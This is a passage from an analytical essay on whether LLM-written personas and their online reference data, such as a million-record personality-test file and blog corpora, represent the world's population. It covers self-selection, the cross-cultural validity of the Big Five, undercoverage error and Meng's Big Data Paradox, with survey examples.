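Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined a wider range of people in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from the "about" pages of websites, extracted the writers' interests, social roles and locations, and tested ten filters for quality and for English. Some of the quality filters selected more for topic than for quality, so a writer's chance of being kept depended on their occupation or hobby. Some of the language filters failed to recognise English from certain parts of the world. These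 measurements support the earlier suspicion about mixed or regional English, although a large language model may recognise such writing better than those filters did.

### Writing and checking the persona

After filtering, the model reads all of an author's remaining posts and writes the persona. The instructions allow it to include age, sex, occupation or location only where the posts explicitly support them, and to return nothing if there is too little to go on. In practice, the model also guesses, describing one published persona as "likely Asian, possibly Chinese" and another as "a likely young, liberal-minded individual, possibly American". The scoring instructions permit a few confident inferences of this kind.

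The guesses make it hard to tell who is in the finished set. A survey records each respondent's age, but many personas contain only a hint of it. If the model tends to describe authors as young unless they mention grandchildren, the few older writers who passed every filter may become younger personas. How often this happens is unknown, but a researcher could check for this kind of user augmentation error in the blog corpus, where every author has stated an age.

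A second model then scores each persona on faithfulness, coverage of the author's main traits, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Between 26% and 28% of personas from each platform fail. The user counts come from Lei and colleagues, who also score their longer profiles for novelty (how interesting, distinctive and memorable they are). If that score helped determine which users remained, it put people with uneventful lives at a disadvantage, and such people are common, especially among those a government might want to ask about bus timetables or pensions.

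Hu and colleagues have since audited the process. Four people compared 210 original posts with their cleaned versions and 210 personas with the posts behind them, taking 70 of each from every platform. They judged 207 cleaned posts and 208 personas faithful. This is good evidence that the personas match the surviving posts, but it tells us nothing about the people the filters removed, because the auditors compared each persona only with its own source and not with a population.

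Lei and colleagues describe their data as "ensuring both breadth and representativeness" because the data cover several platforms and many topics. Other projects that use this collection may inherit the same gaps. *OdysSim* (2026), a project to build models that simulate human behaviour, lists it among roughly sixty sources, though the others may dilute the gaps. But if a persona set from Hu and colleagues agrees with a model trained on the same filtered posts, that agreement is not independent confirmation.

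### How public text is spread across the world

Researchers can compare where online text comes from with census figures even when they know nothing else about the writers. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2019) does this for tweets and web pages whose country could be identified. It reports that the correlation between a country's population and the amount of text it produces is 0.60 for Twitter and 0.49 for the web. The correlation would be 1 if every country produced text in proportion to its population. Squaring these figures suggests that population accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in the amount of Twitter text, and about a quarter for web pages.

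The two sources also represented very different populations, and Twitter better reflected which languages people use in a country. Combining platforms can therefore fill some gaps, which favors the current version of Hu and colleagues' corpus over the one based on blogs alone. However, the pipeline keeps only English, which limits this benefit. Dunn and Adams counted text in many languages, and the English text alone from those platforms would almost certainly match the world's population less well.

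National totals also hide differences within a country. A country could have the right share of the world's tweets even if all of them were written in its capital. A good match between countries is therefore necessary, but not enough, to represent the villagers over 70 in the earlier example.

### Recording people who do not write

People who cannot read or write can still describe a day's work, a dispute with a landlord or a visit to the clinic. Speech is therefore the most obvious way to reach people who leave no public text, but many speech collections require participants to read. For most of the recordings in Common Voice, the software organisation Mozilla asked volunteers to read sentences from a screen. This method excludes people who can't read, and the recordings don't contain the speakers' own thoughts.

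Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) avoided the first problem in *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*. They gathered 142 hours of West African radio in more than ten languages, and separately recorded about 10,000 short clips in four languages for a voice assistant for people who cannot read. They used these data to build the first speech recognition models for Maninka, Pular and Susu, which about 10 million people speak. The radio archive cost little to collect because the material had already been broadcast. But neither source would support a persona of an ordinary listener, because radio mostly carries presenters, officials and guests, and the clips consist of short phrases that a phone assistant needs to understand.

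Phone services come closer to a spoken blog. CGNet Swara, which started in rural central India in 2010, lets people call a number to record a report about their area or listen to reports by others. A caller doesn't need an internet connection or the ability to read, but she must have a phone, know that the service exists and want to speak in public. Callers therefore still select themselves, and moderators check the recordings and decide which to publish.

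Interviewing people in a random sample of homes could avoid most of this self-selection, but would cost much more. At 150 words a minute, a person would have to talk for about 48 minutes to match the average blogger's 7,250 words in the 2004 corpus. Recording a thousand villagers would take about 800 hours, more than five times the length of the West African radio archive. The project would also have to pay for travel, interviewers who speak the local language, and people to transcribe and probably translate the recordings, since speech recognition is weakest in the languages where it would save the most work.

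People would also choose their words differently in a recorded interview than in a blog, because a stranger asks the questions, perhaps with a son or husband in the room. A voice can identify the speaker, so recordings need better protection than public posts. But the interviewer can ask directly about age, income and schooling, and can ask for consent, which nobody sought from the bloggers of 2004 before turning them into personas. A few hundred interviews would be a tiny collection next to 136 million texts, but they could include people missing from blogs, such as the bus driver.

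## Who takes personality tests on the internet

Researchers need answers from real people to check personas written from posts. Hu and colleagues took theirs from the Open-Source Psychometrics Project, a website with free personality tests. In its 50-item IPIP test, visitors rate short English statements, such as "I am the life of the party" and "I worry about things", on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, describes the site as a place to take tests for entertainment or to learn about personality assessment.

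Visitors also have to agree to share their answers. R Documentation's *Big Five personality questionnaire* describes an earlier file of about 20,000 answers to a similar Big Five test. According to this description, the website announced at the start that it would record responses for research and asked for consent at the end. To enter such a file, the retired bus driver would have to go online, come across the test, be interested enough to finish 50 statements about himself, and consent to sharing his answers.

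### A million records, but fewer people

Hu and colleagues use a file from November 2018 that contains 1,015,341 records, and they report the same number of human responses. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires, removed the 13.9% of these records that had a missing or invalid answer and kept 874,434.

Some people may also appear more than once. The file shows how many records came from the same internet address, and *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) kept only complete records whose address appeared once. This left 603,322 records and excluded the roughly 31% of complete records that shared an address with at least one other. Some of these are probably repeat attempts by one person, and others come from families, classmates or colleagues on the same connection. Removing them all avoids double counting but also excludes people who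 share a connection, who may be poorer than those who don't.

### What the file records about each person

*IPIP-FFM Dataset* (2018), a description of the file on a data-sharing site, lists answers, response times, screen dimensions and geographic information. It does not mention age, sex, education, income, or whether someone lives in a town or a village, though the geographic information might give a rough idea of the last.

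If the file doesn't record age or education, researchers can't work out what share of the test-takers were over 65 or had left school at 15. They can't compare the group's age and education with census figures, and they can't identify older or less educated respondents to give them more weight.

The earlier file, with 19,719 records from around 2012, includes age, gender, race and country. The tutorial *Know your population and know your model* (2019) treats it as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, and uses it to show how to adjust personality scores for age and gender. But the file has no data on education, so the adjustment assumes either that the volunteers are as educated as the population or that education is unrelated to personality. The tutorial calls this a major limitation.

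IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* recommends avoiding the earlier file, partly because its labels leave unclear whether high scores on one trait mean emotional stability or the opposite. It describes the 2018 file as much better documented. The 2018 file is also larger and cleaner, but it apparently contains less information about who the respondents were.

### 223 countries, but mostly one

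*Data Analysis of Big Five Results*, an analysis on a personal website, counts 546,403 records from the United States, or 54% of the file, although Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia come next, with far fewer records each. The test is in English, so it attracts people from English-speaking countries.

The same analysis yields 224 country codes, one more than Hu and colleagues report. Of these, 58 have fewer than ten records each. They make up about a quarter of the codes but at most 522 of the records, or about one in every 2,000.

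The published country averages also show roughly how small some of the other samples are. Each person's extraversion score is a whole number, so the decimals of an average depend on how many people it includes. Rwanda's average of 2.09375 is exactly 67 divided by 32, and its averages for two other traits also fit 32 records. By the same reasoning, Cuba probably has 24 records and Ethiopia, with more than 100 million inhabitants, has 277. Rwanda and the United States each count once among the 223 countries and regions, although the United States has half a million records.

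The number of countries in a study also depends on how many respondents it requires from each. Two studies used data from online tests run by the psychologist John Johnson. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) required at least 35 respondents per country and kept 135 countries. *Personality traits across countries* required more than 1,000 and kept 22, even though it started with 619,150 people.

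Researchers often treat a long list of countries as evidence of coverage. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) says the geographical diversity of its personality data "ensures that the findings are generalizable across different cultural contexts", but the data include 212,625 people from the United States, almost ten times as many as from Canada.

### "Representative" in one place, self-selected in another

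Hu and colleagues call this file representative, though they acknowledge that its respondents chose to take the test. They assess representativeness by comparing the distribution of the personas' personality answers with that of the test-takers, which shows only whether the personas resemble the people who took the test.

Hu and colleagues do have a practical reason for their choice. They match personas to individual sets of 50 answers, so they need many complete records, and they know of no larger public data set of this kind. A random sample of 1,000 people would provide far fewer combinations of answers to match.

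IPIP advises against using ready-made norms, the published averages with which people compare their own scores, because it is rarely clear which population a sample represents: "Most 'norms' are misleading, and therefore they should not be used". It recommends comparing people with a group they belong to, such as students with the rest of their class. Treating the file as the standard for all of humanity makes a much broader comparison than IPIP recommends.

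### Young, educated and interested in themselves

The 2018 file apparently doesn't record age or education, so the best evidence about its respondents comes from similar websites that do. Their visitors are mostly young, and about three in five are women.

*Characteristic Characteristics* (2011) analysed nearly 21,000 people who took a 300-item IPIP test online in 1999 and 2000. They found the site on their own or heard about it from others, rather than being recruited. Their average age was 26, and 63% were female. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* reports an average age of 28 and 60% women in a later sample of 320,128 Americans aged 19 to 69. *The Well-Being Benefits of Person-Culture Match Are Contingent on Basic Personality Traits* reports an average age of 25.5 and 62% women among 2.67 million people in 102 countries who used a third website. The Open-Source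 Psychometrics Project offers much the same thing as these sites, and the figures hardly changed over many years, so its audience is probably similar, though it could differ.

The best comparison between online volunteers and people chosen by survey researchers comes from Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The paper compares volunteers on a personality website in 14 low- and middle-income countries with respondents to World Bank surveys that were mostly representative of people in cities. Of the volunteers, 81% had a college education, compared with 25% of the survey respondents. Including villages in the surveys would probably have widened the gap. The website offered the test in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, so an English-only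 test may attract an even narrower group in a country like Colombia.

In *Should We Trust Web-Based Studies?* (2004), a well-known defence of web samples, the psychologist Samuel Gosling and colleagues compared 361,703 web respondents with 510 samples from published psychology studies. They found the web sample relatively diverse in gender, age, social class and region. Repeat and frivolous responses had little effect on the findings, which agreed with those from traditional methods.

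This is a strong argument for psychologists who would otherwise test undergraduates, especially in research on how traits relate to each other. But it isn't an argument that volunteers match a whole population, as a reference sample must.

The volunteers' trait scores are harder to compare with everyone else's. In a random sample of 10,000 records from the 2018 file, *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* found average scores of 39.3 for openness and 37.6 for agreeableness, on a scale from 10 to 50. Extraversion and emotional stability both averaged 29.3, close to the midpoint of 30.

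People who seek out personality tests may be unusually curious, which would raise the average for openness. People may also give flattering answers about their ideas and their kindness wherever they take the test. If curiosity explains the high score, matching personas to this file would select too many curious ones, but if flattery explains it, the whole population might score about the same. To find out, someone would have to give the same 50 statements to a random sample of residents and compare the results.

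### Whether a score means the same for everyone

Even if the website attracted poor villagers over 70, their scores would be useful only if the test measured the same traits in them as in its usual visitors. One openness item is "I use difficult words". A graduate in Boston may agree out of a love of ideas, while a Hausa-speaking farmer may disagree only because his English is limited. An extraversion item is about talking to many different people at parties, which makes little sense to someone who never goes to parties.

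Psychologists can check for this problem by looking at which answers go together. If several questions measure conscientiousness, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others, and less so on questions about different traits. Factor analysis, a statistical method, groups questions by these patterns. In the United States, the groups usually match the Big Five.

Laajaj and colleagues looked for the same groups in 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, most of them conducted face to face. They compared the results with those of 198,356 website volunteers from 14 of these countries and used a sample of 642 American adults as a benchmark. All the questions came from the Big Five Inventory, which was designed to measure the same traits as the questionnaire in the reference file.

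The fairest comparison uses 15 questions, three for each trait, that were available in 23 of the surveys and in both other samples. The last column of the table shows how closely the grouping of questions resembles the American one. A value of 1 means the patterns are identical, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fairly similar.

| Respondents | Average correlation, same trait | Average correlation, different traits | Similarity to US pattern |
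|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in poorer countries | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Website volunteers in poorer countries | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| American adults | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 |

All 15 questions fell into the expected groups in only two of the 23 surveys. The website data produced the expected groups in 10 of 14 countries. In Ghana, the similarity to the American pattern was 0.68 in the survey and 0.97 among the website's volunteers, and in Vietnam it was 0.69 and 0.98. In Sri Lanka, however, the volunteers' figure was slightly lower than the survey's.

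Poor measurement can lead to wrong conclusions about people. In American research, conscientious people tend to earn more, but Laajaj and colleagues found no significant link between conscientiousness and income in 10 of the 14 countries with World Bank surveys. This doesn't establish that being organised has no effect on income in those countries. The surveys may have failed to measure conscientiousness, since the questions about it were the ones that most often fell into the wrong group.

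### Why the answers lose their pattern

National culture can't easily explain the gap, because the volunteers and the survey respondents live in the same countries, though a graduate in Accra who takes personality tests for fun may have more in common with an American student than with a Ghanaian farmer. Translation doesn't explain it either, because the gap was about as large in Colombia and Kenya, where the survey and the website shared a language.

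Many people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which psychologists call acquiescence. A respondent might give 5 out of 5 both to "I stay relaxed under stress" and to "I get nervous easily." The second statement counts against emotional stability, so its score becomes 1, and her average of 3 makes her look about as calm as most people. In this set of 15 questions, agreeing with any agreeableness or openness question raised the score for that trait, so the same habit would make her look extremely agreeable and open.

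Researchers can estimate this habit from contradictory answers and subtract it. The woman's two answers average 5, where a consistent person's would average 3, so the correction takes two points off each of her raw answers. Before applying this correction, Laajaj and colleagues found 17 cases in which a question was negatively correlated with others about the same trait, and afterwards they found one. The habit was stronger among people with weaker literacy. The figures in the table already include the correction, so other problems must remain.

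The evidence is mixed on whether limited schooling explains why survey respondents' answers differ from the American pattern. Answers from regions with lower literacy scores looked less like that pattern, but the relationship was no longer significant once Laajaj and colleagues accounted for differences between countries. When they kept only survey respondents with some college education, the similarity to the American pattern stayed at 0.73. If a lack of education were the main problem, these respondents' answers should have looked more like the website volunteers'.

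The interviewers also influenced the answers. On average, the interviewer explained 5.3% of the variation in trait scores, and in some regions up to 25%. Interviewers often work in different places, so part of this could reflect real differences between respondents. But in two surveys that assigned interviewers at random, they still explained 9% of the variation in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. An interviewer may nod when someone claims to be hard-working, or may score a long reply differently than another interviewer would.

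To test the effect of interviewing, Laajaj and colleagues ran an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers who had finished primary school. They interviewed about 40%, chosen at random, and gave the others the same 22 questions on paper. The paper answers fitted the five traits slightly better on every measure, but no difference was statistically significant, and they still fitted worse than the answers from the website.

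Motivation may explain part of the remaining gap. Someone who seeks out a personality test wants an accurate result, so they have a reason to think about each question. A farmer halfway through a long household survey gains nothing by deciding whether he is "somewhat" or "strongly" organised. Laajaj and colleagues suggest this as one of several factors and don't identify a main cause.

Interviewing the people missing from the reference sample would therefore not be enough to repair it. If a researcher added interviews with 10,000 villagers to the million online records, any difference in scores could come from personality, the interviewers or a habit of agreeing. Laajaj and colleagues recommend letting people answer on their own where possible, balancing statements that point in opposite directions, improving translations and assigning interviewers at random. These steps should reduce the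 distortion, but the Colombian experiment suggests they may not remove it.

### Two traits in the Bolivian Amazon

The anthropologist Michael Gurven and his colleagues studied the Tsimane, forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon who are even further from the usual test-takers. Many of them can't read. For *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), the team gave 632 Tsimane adults a translation of the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The five traits did not emerge clearly. UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science* reports that the team instead found two broad dimensions, prosociality and industriousness.

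The researchers also asked 430 adults to describe their spouses instead of themselves, and the fit did not improve. It was also no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school. When they removed the reversed statements, which can confuse people who tend to agree, the researchers saw signs of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the overall fit was still poor.

Gurven's team suggests that life in a small society may shape how personality varies. People may have fewer separate ways to differ in a village where almost everyone farms, hunts and raises children than in a city with thousands of occupations. But a translated questionnaire may also miss differences that the Tsimane would describe in other words. The study is strong evidence that this test doesn't work as intended among them, and weaker evidence that they have only two personality traits.

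The World Bank survey in Bolivia, whose respondents lived mostly in cities, was one of the two in which all 15 questions fell into the expected groups. A single file labelled "Bolivia" could therefore include people for whom the test works and people for whom it doesn't.

### Studies that find the five traits

Many studies find the Big Five across cultures. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) summarises a study of 56 nations by Schmitt and colleagues, who found the five traits in the combined answers and in each of ten world regions. *Personality traits across countries* compares 130,602 people from 22 countries and argues that their personalities are more alike than different.

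These results count against the idea that the Big Five are an American invention, but they provide little evidence about the groups missing from online data. Laajaj and colleagues note that earlier support for the five traits came mostly from highly educated people, often college students. The 22-country study used volunteers who took an English-language test on a website that didn't record education or occupation. If similar kinds of people take part in every country, their answers may look similar even where the rest of the population differs.

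Another reply is that designers of short questionnaires often choose questions that cover different sides of a trait, so weak correlations between the questions don't prove that the test has failed. This is a fair objection to judging the surveys by their correlations alone, but it can't explain the gap between the surveys and the website, because the comparison used the same 15 questions for both.

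A study in Germany found the five traits whether people spoke to an interviewer or filled in the form themselves, which suggests that interviews don't always obscure them. Rammstedt and colleagues, however, found that the five-trait pattern was clear among highly educated people and blurred among the less educated. So the problem may also affect less educated people in rich countries, although probably to a lesser degree.

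Laajaj and colleagues accept that the five traits may exist everywhere and that ordinary surveys may fail to detect them. They advise researchers to show that the questions group as expected in their own data before drawing conclusions about any trait. For a reference sample, this means checking the pattern separately among older people, villagers and people with little schooling. The 2018 file apparently doesn't identify any of these groups, so a good fit across all its records could hide a poor fit among their few members.

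## How large an error the missing people cause

Leaving people out can shift the result even if a questionnaire works equally well for everyone. When the result is an average, such as the share who agree with a statement or the mean extraversion score, simple arithmetic gives the size of the shift.

### The undercoverage formula

Suppose a share *m* of the target population is missing from the data. The average for the whole population is then a mix of two averages:

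population average = (1 − *m*) × covered average + *m* × missing average

A researcher who has only the covered people will report their average. Subtracting the population average from it leaves the error:

error = *m* × (covered average − missing average)

In the district with the bank counter, 20% of adults are offline. The counter is relied on by 30% of online adults and 90% of offline adults, which makes 42% of all adults. Counting only online adults gives 30%, an error of 0.2 × (30 − 90) = −12 percentage points.

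Suppose that 60% of online people and 40% of offline people agree with some statement. ITU estimates that 24% of the world's people are offline. At that rate, the true share who agree is 55.2%, so the online figure is 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points too high. With 68% offline, as in low-income countries, the true share is 46.4% and the online figure is 13.6 points too high. An online poll there would report that a majority agrees with the statement when most people don't.

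There is no error when the covered and missing people have the same average, however many people are missing. If 60% of both online and offline people agree, a poll that misses 68% of a country still gets the right answer. The averages can also match because differences among the missing people cancel out. If 80% of one half of the missing people agree and 40% of the other half do, their average is still 60%. The national figure would be correct, but a researcher who used it to describe either half would be 20 points off.

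The size of the error depends on the question as well as the data. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) makes this point about online surveys in general. The same data set can be accurate about voting and badly wrong about banking.

Personas written from public posts leave out everyone who doesn't publish, and most of those people are online. If 10% of a population writes in public, *m* is 90%, and the error is 90% of the difference between the writers and everyone else. A 5-point difference then causes a 4.5-point error, close to the 4.8-point error that a 20-point difference causes when 24% are missing.

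### Meng's identity

When only a tiny fraction of people take part, *m* is close to 1 for every data set and no longer helps to compare them. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a more useful way to write the same error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits it into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they vary. The remaining factor, ρ (rho), is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. If people who agree with a statement are more likely to be included than people who disagree, ρ is positive and the estimate is too high.

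The derivation starts with a marker *R*, which is 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. The difference between the sample average and the population average equals the covariance of *R* with the answer, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that standard deviation by *f* gives the middle factor. The derivation uses only algebra, so the result holds for random samples, volunteers and blogs if the recorded answers are accurate.

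The formula can be checked against the bank counter example. If every internet user in the district replied, *f* would be 0.8 and the middle factor would be 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.49, and the correlation between being online and relying on the counter is about −0.49. Multiplying the three factors gives an error of −0.12, the same 12 points as before.

Random selection keeps ρ close to zero because chance alone decides who is included. The typical size of ρ is about one divided by the square root of the population, or roughly 0.00001 for the world's 8.3 billion people. It can be larger when people choose whether to take part.

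The identity also gives an effective sample size, the number of people drawn at random whose average would typically be as far from the truth as the biased sample's. It is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by ρ². Meng used a large survey from the 2016 American election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. At that correlation, a poll of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the appropriate margin is about 5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger biased sample makes researchers more confident in a wrong answer.

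### What a million test-takers are worth

The reference sample used by Hu and colleagues has 1,015,341 records. The world has 8.3 billion people, so *f* is about 0.00012 and the middle factor is about 90. The table shows the result for a statement that exactly half the world agrees with.

| Assumed correlation | Error | Worth as many randomly drawn people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.5 points | about 122 |
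| 0.005 | 22.6 points | about 5 |

Both correlations are assumptions chosen for illustration. Nobody has measured the real ones or could calculate them from the file alone, because it contains only people who took the test. To calculate ρ, a researcher would need to know the world's true average, which is what the file is being used to estimate.

The assumed correlations, though tiny, describe ordinary differences in who takes part. About 12 in every 100,000 people are in the file. A correlation of 0.001 means that about 13 in 100,000 of those who agree are in it, compared with 11 in 100,000 of those who disagree, so those who agree are about 20% more likely to take part. Curious people might well be 20% more likely than others to take a personality test for fun. For a correlation of 0.005, people who agree would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to take part. That is a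 large difference for a personality trait, though not for something like the ability to read English.

Meng shows that the correlation's upper limit depends on *f* and on how evenly opinion is divided. If the population is evenly split, the limit for this file is only about 0.011, which would require everyone in the file to agree. A correlation of 0.005 is therefore almost half the maximum.

The known figures are enough to calculate the correlation between taking the test and one attribute, living in the United States. Americans make up 54% of the records and about 4% of the world, which implies a correlation of about 0.028. The limit is higher here because Americans are a small minority of the world. Personality is surely much less closely tied to taking the test than nationality is, so this figure doesn't give the correlation for extraversion. But the imbalance will somewhat skew the records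 on any trait where Americans differ from other people.

The choice of target population matters less. With a correlation of 0.001 and a target of six billion adults instead of everyone alive, the file would be as accurate as a random sample of about 170 people. If the target were everyone alive and the correlation stayed the same, the 603,322 complete records with a unique internet address would be as accurate as a random sample of about 73 people.

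### Large surveys that overstated vaccination

Researchers can measure the correlation when an official count gives the true answer. In 2021, American health authorities counted first doses of COVID-19 vaccine while several online surveys asked adults whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the count.

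| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while those of the two large surveys were far too narrow and missed it in almost every round. In April, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official count may have been slightly wrong, but even a 5% error would leave the Facebook survey at least 14 points too high.

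The errors grew between January and May, so the two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This undermines the common defence that biased data still show changes correctly. The Facebook survey's team had urged caution about its absolute figures and intended it mainly for comparing places, groups and dates.

Bradley and colleagues attribute the errors to several steps in recruitment and weighting. The Facebook survey invited only active Facebook users. Its weights covered age, gender and state but not education or race, and even after weighting, people without a four-year degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. Surveys at the time showed lower vaccination rates among people without degrees, so underrepresenting them raised the survey's estimate of vaccination.

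Education and race can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey on both and still overstated vaccination by more than ten points. It could invite only the 81% or so of households for which it had a mobile number or email address, and many of those didn't reply. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the respondents also differed in political allegiance, and that both large surveys had too few rural residents, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Neither survey recorded party allegiance, so the political explanation is plausible but untested.

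Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. In one March round, 21 of the 995 respondents were in this group. Leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point. If their survey weights were about average, the undercoverage formula implies that their vaccination rate was roughly 24 points lower than that of the other respondents, though 21 people are too few for a reliable figure.

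In that round, the Facebook estimate was 14 points less accurate than the Ipsos estimate, so the offline respondents account for very little of the gap. Much of the rest must come from who was invited and who replied among people already online. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure.

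### Leaving offline people out of a good sample

Some survey panels recruit members at random from the whole population and give those without internet access a device or a paper questionnaire. Researchers can directly test the effect of missing offline people by leaving out the members who had no internet access and seeing which results change.

Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) is the broadest test of this kind. Most members of its American panel answered online. The rest, about 18% after weighting, usually answered by post because they didn't use the internet, had no email address or wouldn't give one. More than half of the postal group were 65 or older, and 42% had a family income below $20,000, compared with 10% of the online group.

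When Pew left out the postal group, 279 of 406 estimates changed by one point or not at all. Another 106 changed by two or three points, and 12 by four. The nine that changed by five or more all concerned the internet or digital technology. Estimates of political views hardly changed. Those that changed by three or four points included the shares of people who had a passport, a credit card or a retirement account, who knew the answers to a political quiz, and who had a disability.

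Some results for smaller groups changed far more, as these percentages show.

| Estimate | Online members only | All members |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use the internet daily | 82 | 69 |
| Adults who own a computer | 90 | 80 |
| People aged 65 and over who use the internet daily | 74 | 39 |
| White adults in work | 61 | 62 |
| Black adults in work | 65 | 54 |

Among the online members alone, Black Americans were slightly more likely than white Americans to have a job, but in the full panel they were eight percentage points less likely. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who felt very safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark was ten points higher without the postal group, and interest in reading the Bible was ten points lower. Neither figure changed among adults under 30, few of whom are offline. A simulation could therefore misrepresent how older people feel about crime even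 if its national averages were nearly perfect.

The Dutch LISS panel has about 5,000 households and lent simple computers to the offline ones. In *Does It Pay Off to Include Non-Internet Households in an Internet Panel?*, Leenheer and Scherpenzeel counted 545 such households in early 2010, about a tenth of the panel. Including them brought the panel closer to the Dutch population on every social and demographic measure tested. In *The Impact of Non-Coverage in Web Surveys*, Toepoel and Hendriks (2016) found that the offline members also answered many survey questions differently, but were too few to change the overall results much. They concluded that the computers weren't worth the cost unless researchers wanted to study the offline group itself, although they considered leaving these people out ethically and scientifically problematic.

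Missing people can affect averages and relationships between variables differently. Eckman (2015), in *Does the Inclusion of Non-Internet Households in a Web Panel Reduce Coverage Bias?*, repeated the analyses of five published articles that had used LISS data, but left out the offline households. Many averages would have been biased without them, but few of the estimated relationships between variables changed in a way that mattered. The German Internet Panel, like LISS, gives offline people internet access. In *Equipping the Offline Population with Internet Access in an Online Panel*, Bach, Cornesse and Daikeler (2024) found little evidence that including these people changed the panel's estimates of voting, social engagement and other topics.

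### Internet users who prefer paper

An online survey can miss several times as many people as the official offline figure suggests, because some internet users don't want to answer surveys online. *Who do we not reach with online-only?* (Rembser, 2026) reports that about 18% of the people who joined the German GESIS Panel in 2023 chose paper questionnaires, while official figures put 5% of Germans aged 18 to 74 offline. Among the panel's internet users, those who went online less often, did fewer things there or rated their own internet skills as poor were more likely to choose paper.

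In the latest test, Bretschi, Daikeler and Neumann (2026, *Does Including Internet Users in the Mail Mode Improve the Data Quality*) removed these reluctant internet users, 1,230 of 5,750 members, from the GESIS Panel and kept the members who had been offline when they joined. The share of highly educated people rose from 50% to 53%, further from the 42% in a high-quality face-to-face survey. The share using the internet daily rose from 70% to 74%. The share living alone fell from 26% to 23%, closer to the face-to-face figure of 20%. Age, gender, citizenship and political interest did not change significantly.

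Bretschi and colleagues then repeated three published studies without the reluctant group. About half of the averages shifted significantly, typically by around 1% of their value and at most by 9%. Most of the relationships stayed nearly the same. In one study, the link between satisfaction with democracy and support for decisions by citizens was no longer statistically significant, probably because the sample was smaller, since the estimate had barely moved.

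### How far the reassuring results apply

These panels provide good evidence that, in a rich country with few people offline, most national averages would change little if the offline group were left out. Under the undercoverage formula, with 18% missing, a shift of five points requires a difference of about 28 points between the two groups, and few questions divide people that sharply. Even when the groups differ widely, a small missing share keeps the error small. In *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels*, Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023) report that 71% of American internet users own stocks, compared with 28% of non-users. If 7% of adults are offline, leaving them out raises the estimate of stock ownership by only three points.

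Another American study seems less reassuring. Dutwin and Buskirk compared internet users with non-users on 542 measures. According to Gaia and colleagues' summary, leaving out the non-users would bias more than 100 of these measures by at least 5%, and several by as much as 9%. These are probably percentages of the estimates, not percentage points, because with less than a tenth of people missing, a nine-point error would require the two groups to differ by at least 90 points. Read this way, the study is compatible with Pew's results. An Australian study that Gaia and colleagues also describe found significant differences on more than half of its measures but judged the effect on overall results minor.

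The tests probably understate the effect of missing people, for two reasons. First, Pew weighted its online members to match the whole population on characteristics such as age and education before comparing them, so its figures show the error that remained after this correction. Second, the panels miss many of the people who are hardest to reach, so removing offline members shows only the influence of those who agreed to join. LISS recruited too few of the very oldest offline households. In the GESIS Panel, 9% of all members never used the internet, compared with 18% in the face-to-face survey, though the two surveys asked about it differently and part of the panel had an age limit of 70 at recruitment.

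Free equipment doesn't solve this problem. In a 2021 American survey, 58% of households without internet use at home gave a lack of need or interest as the main reason, and 18% gave cost. Grotophorst and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing such people by phone. They work for NORC, a research organisation whose own panel does this, but the reasons people give for staying offline support the advice. The retired bus driver might answer questions by phone even if he wouldn't use a free tablet.

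The missing share is much larger in poor countries, so the same difference between online and offline people causes a larger error. A 5.6-point difference shifts an average by one point when 18% are missing and by almost four when 68% are. But the difference may be smaller in those countries, because the offline majority includes many ordinary working adults. Gaia and colleagues found that as internet access grew in Europe between 2010 and 2019, the bias from leaving out offline people fell for most measures they studied. The bias was largest for age, education and life satisfaction. None of the panel tests took place in a low-income country, so they can't show which effect is stronger there.

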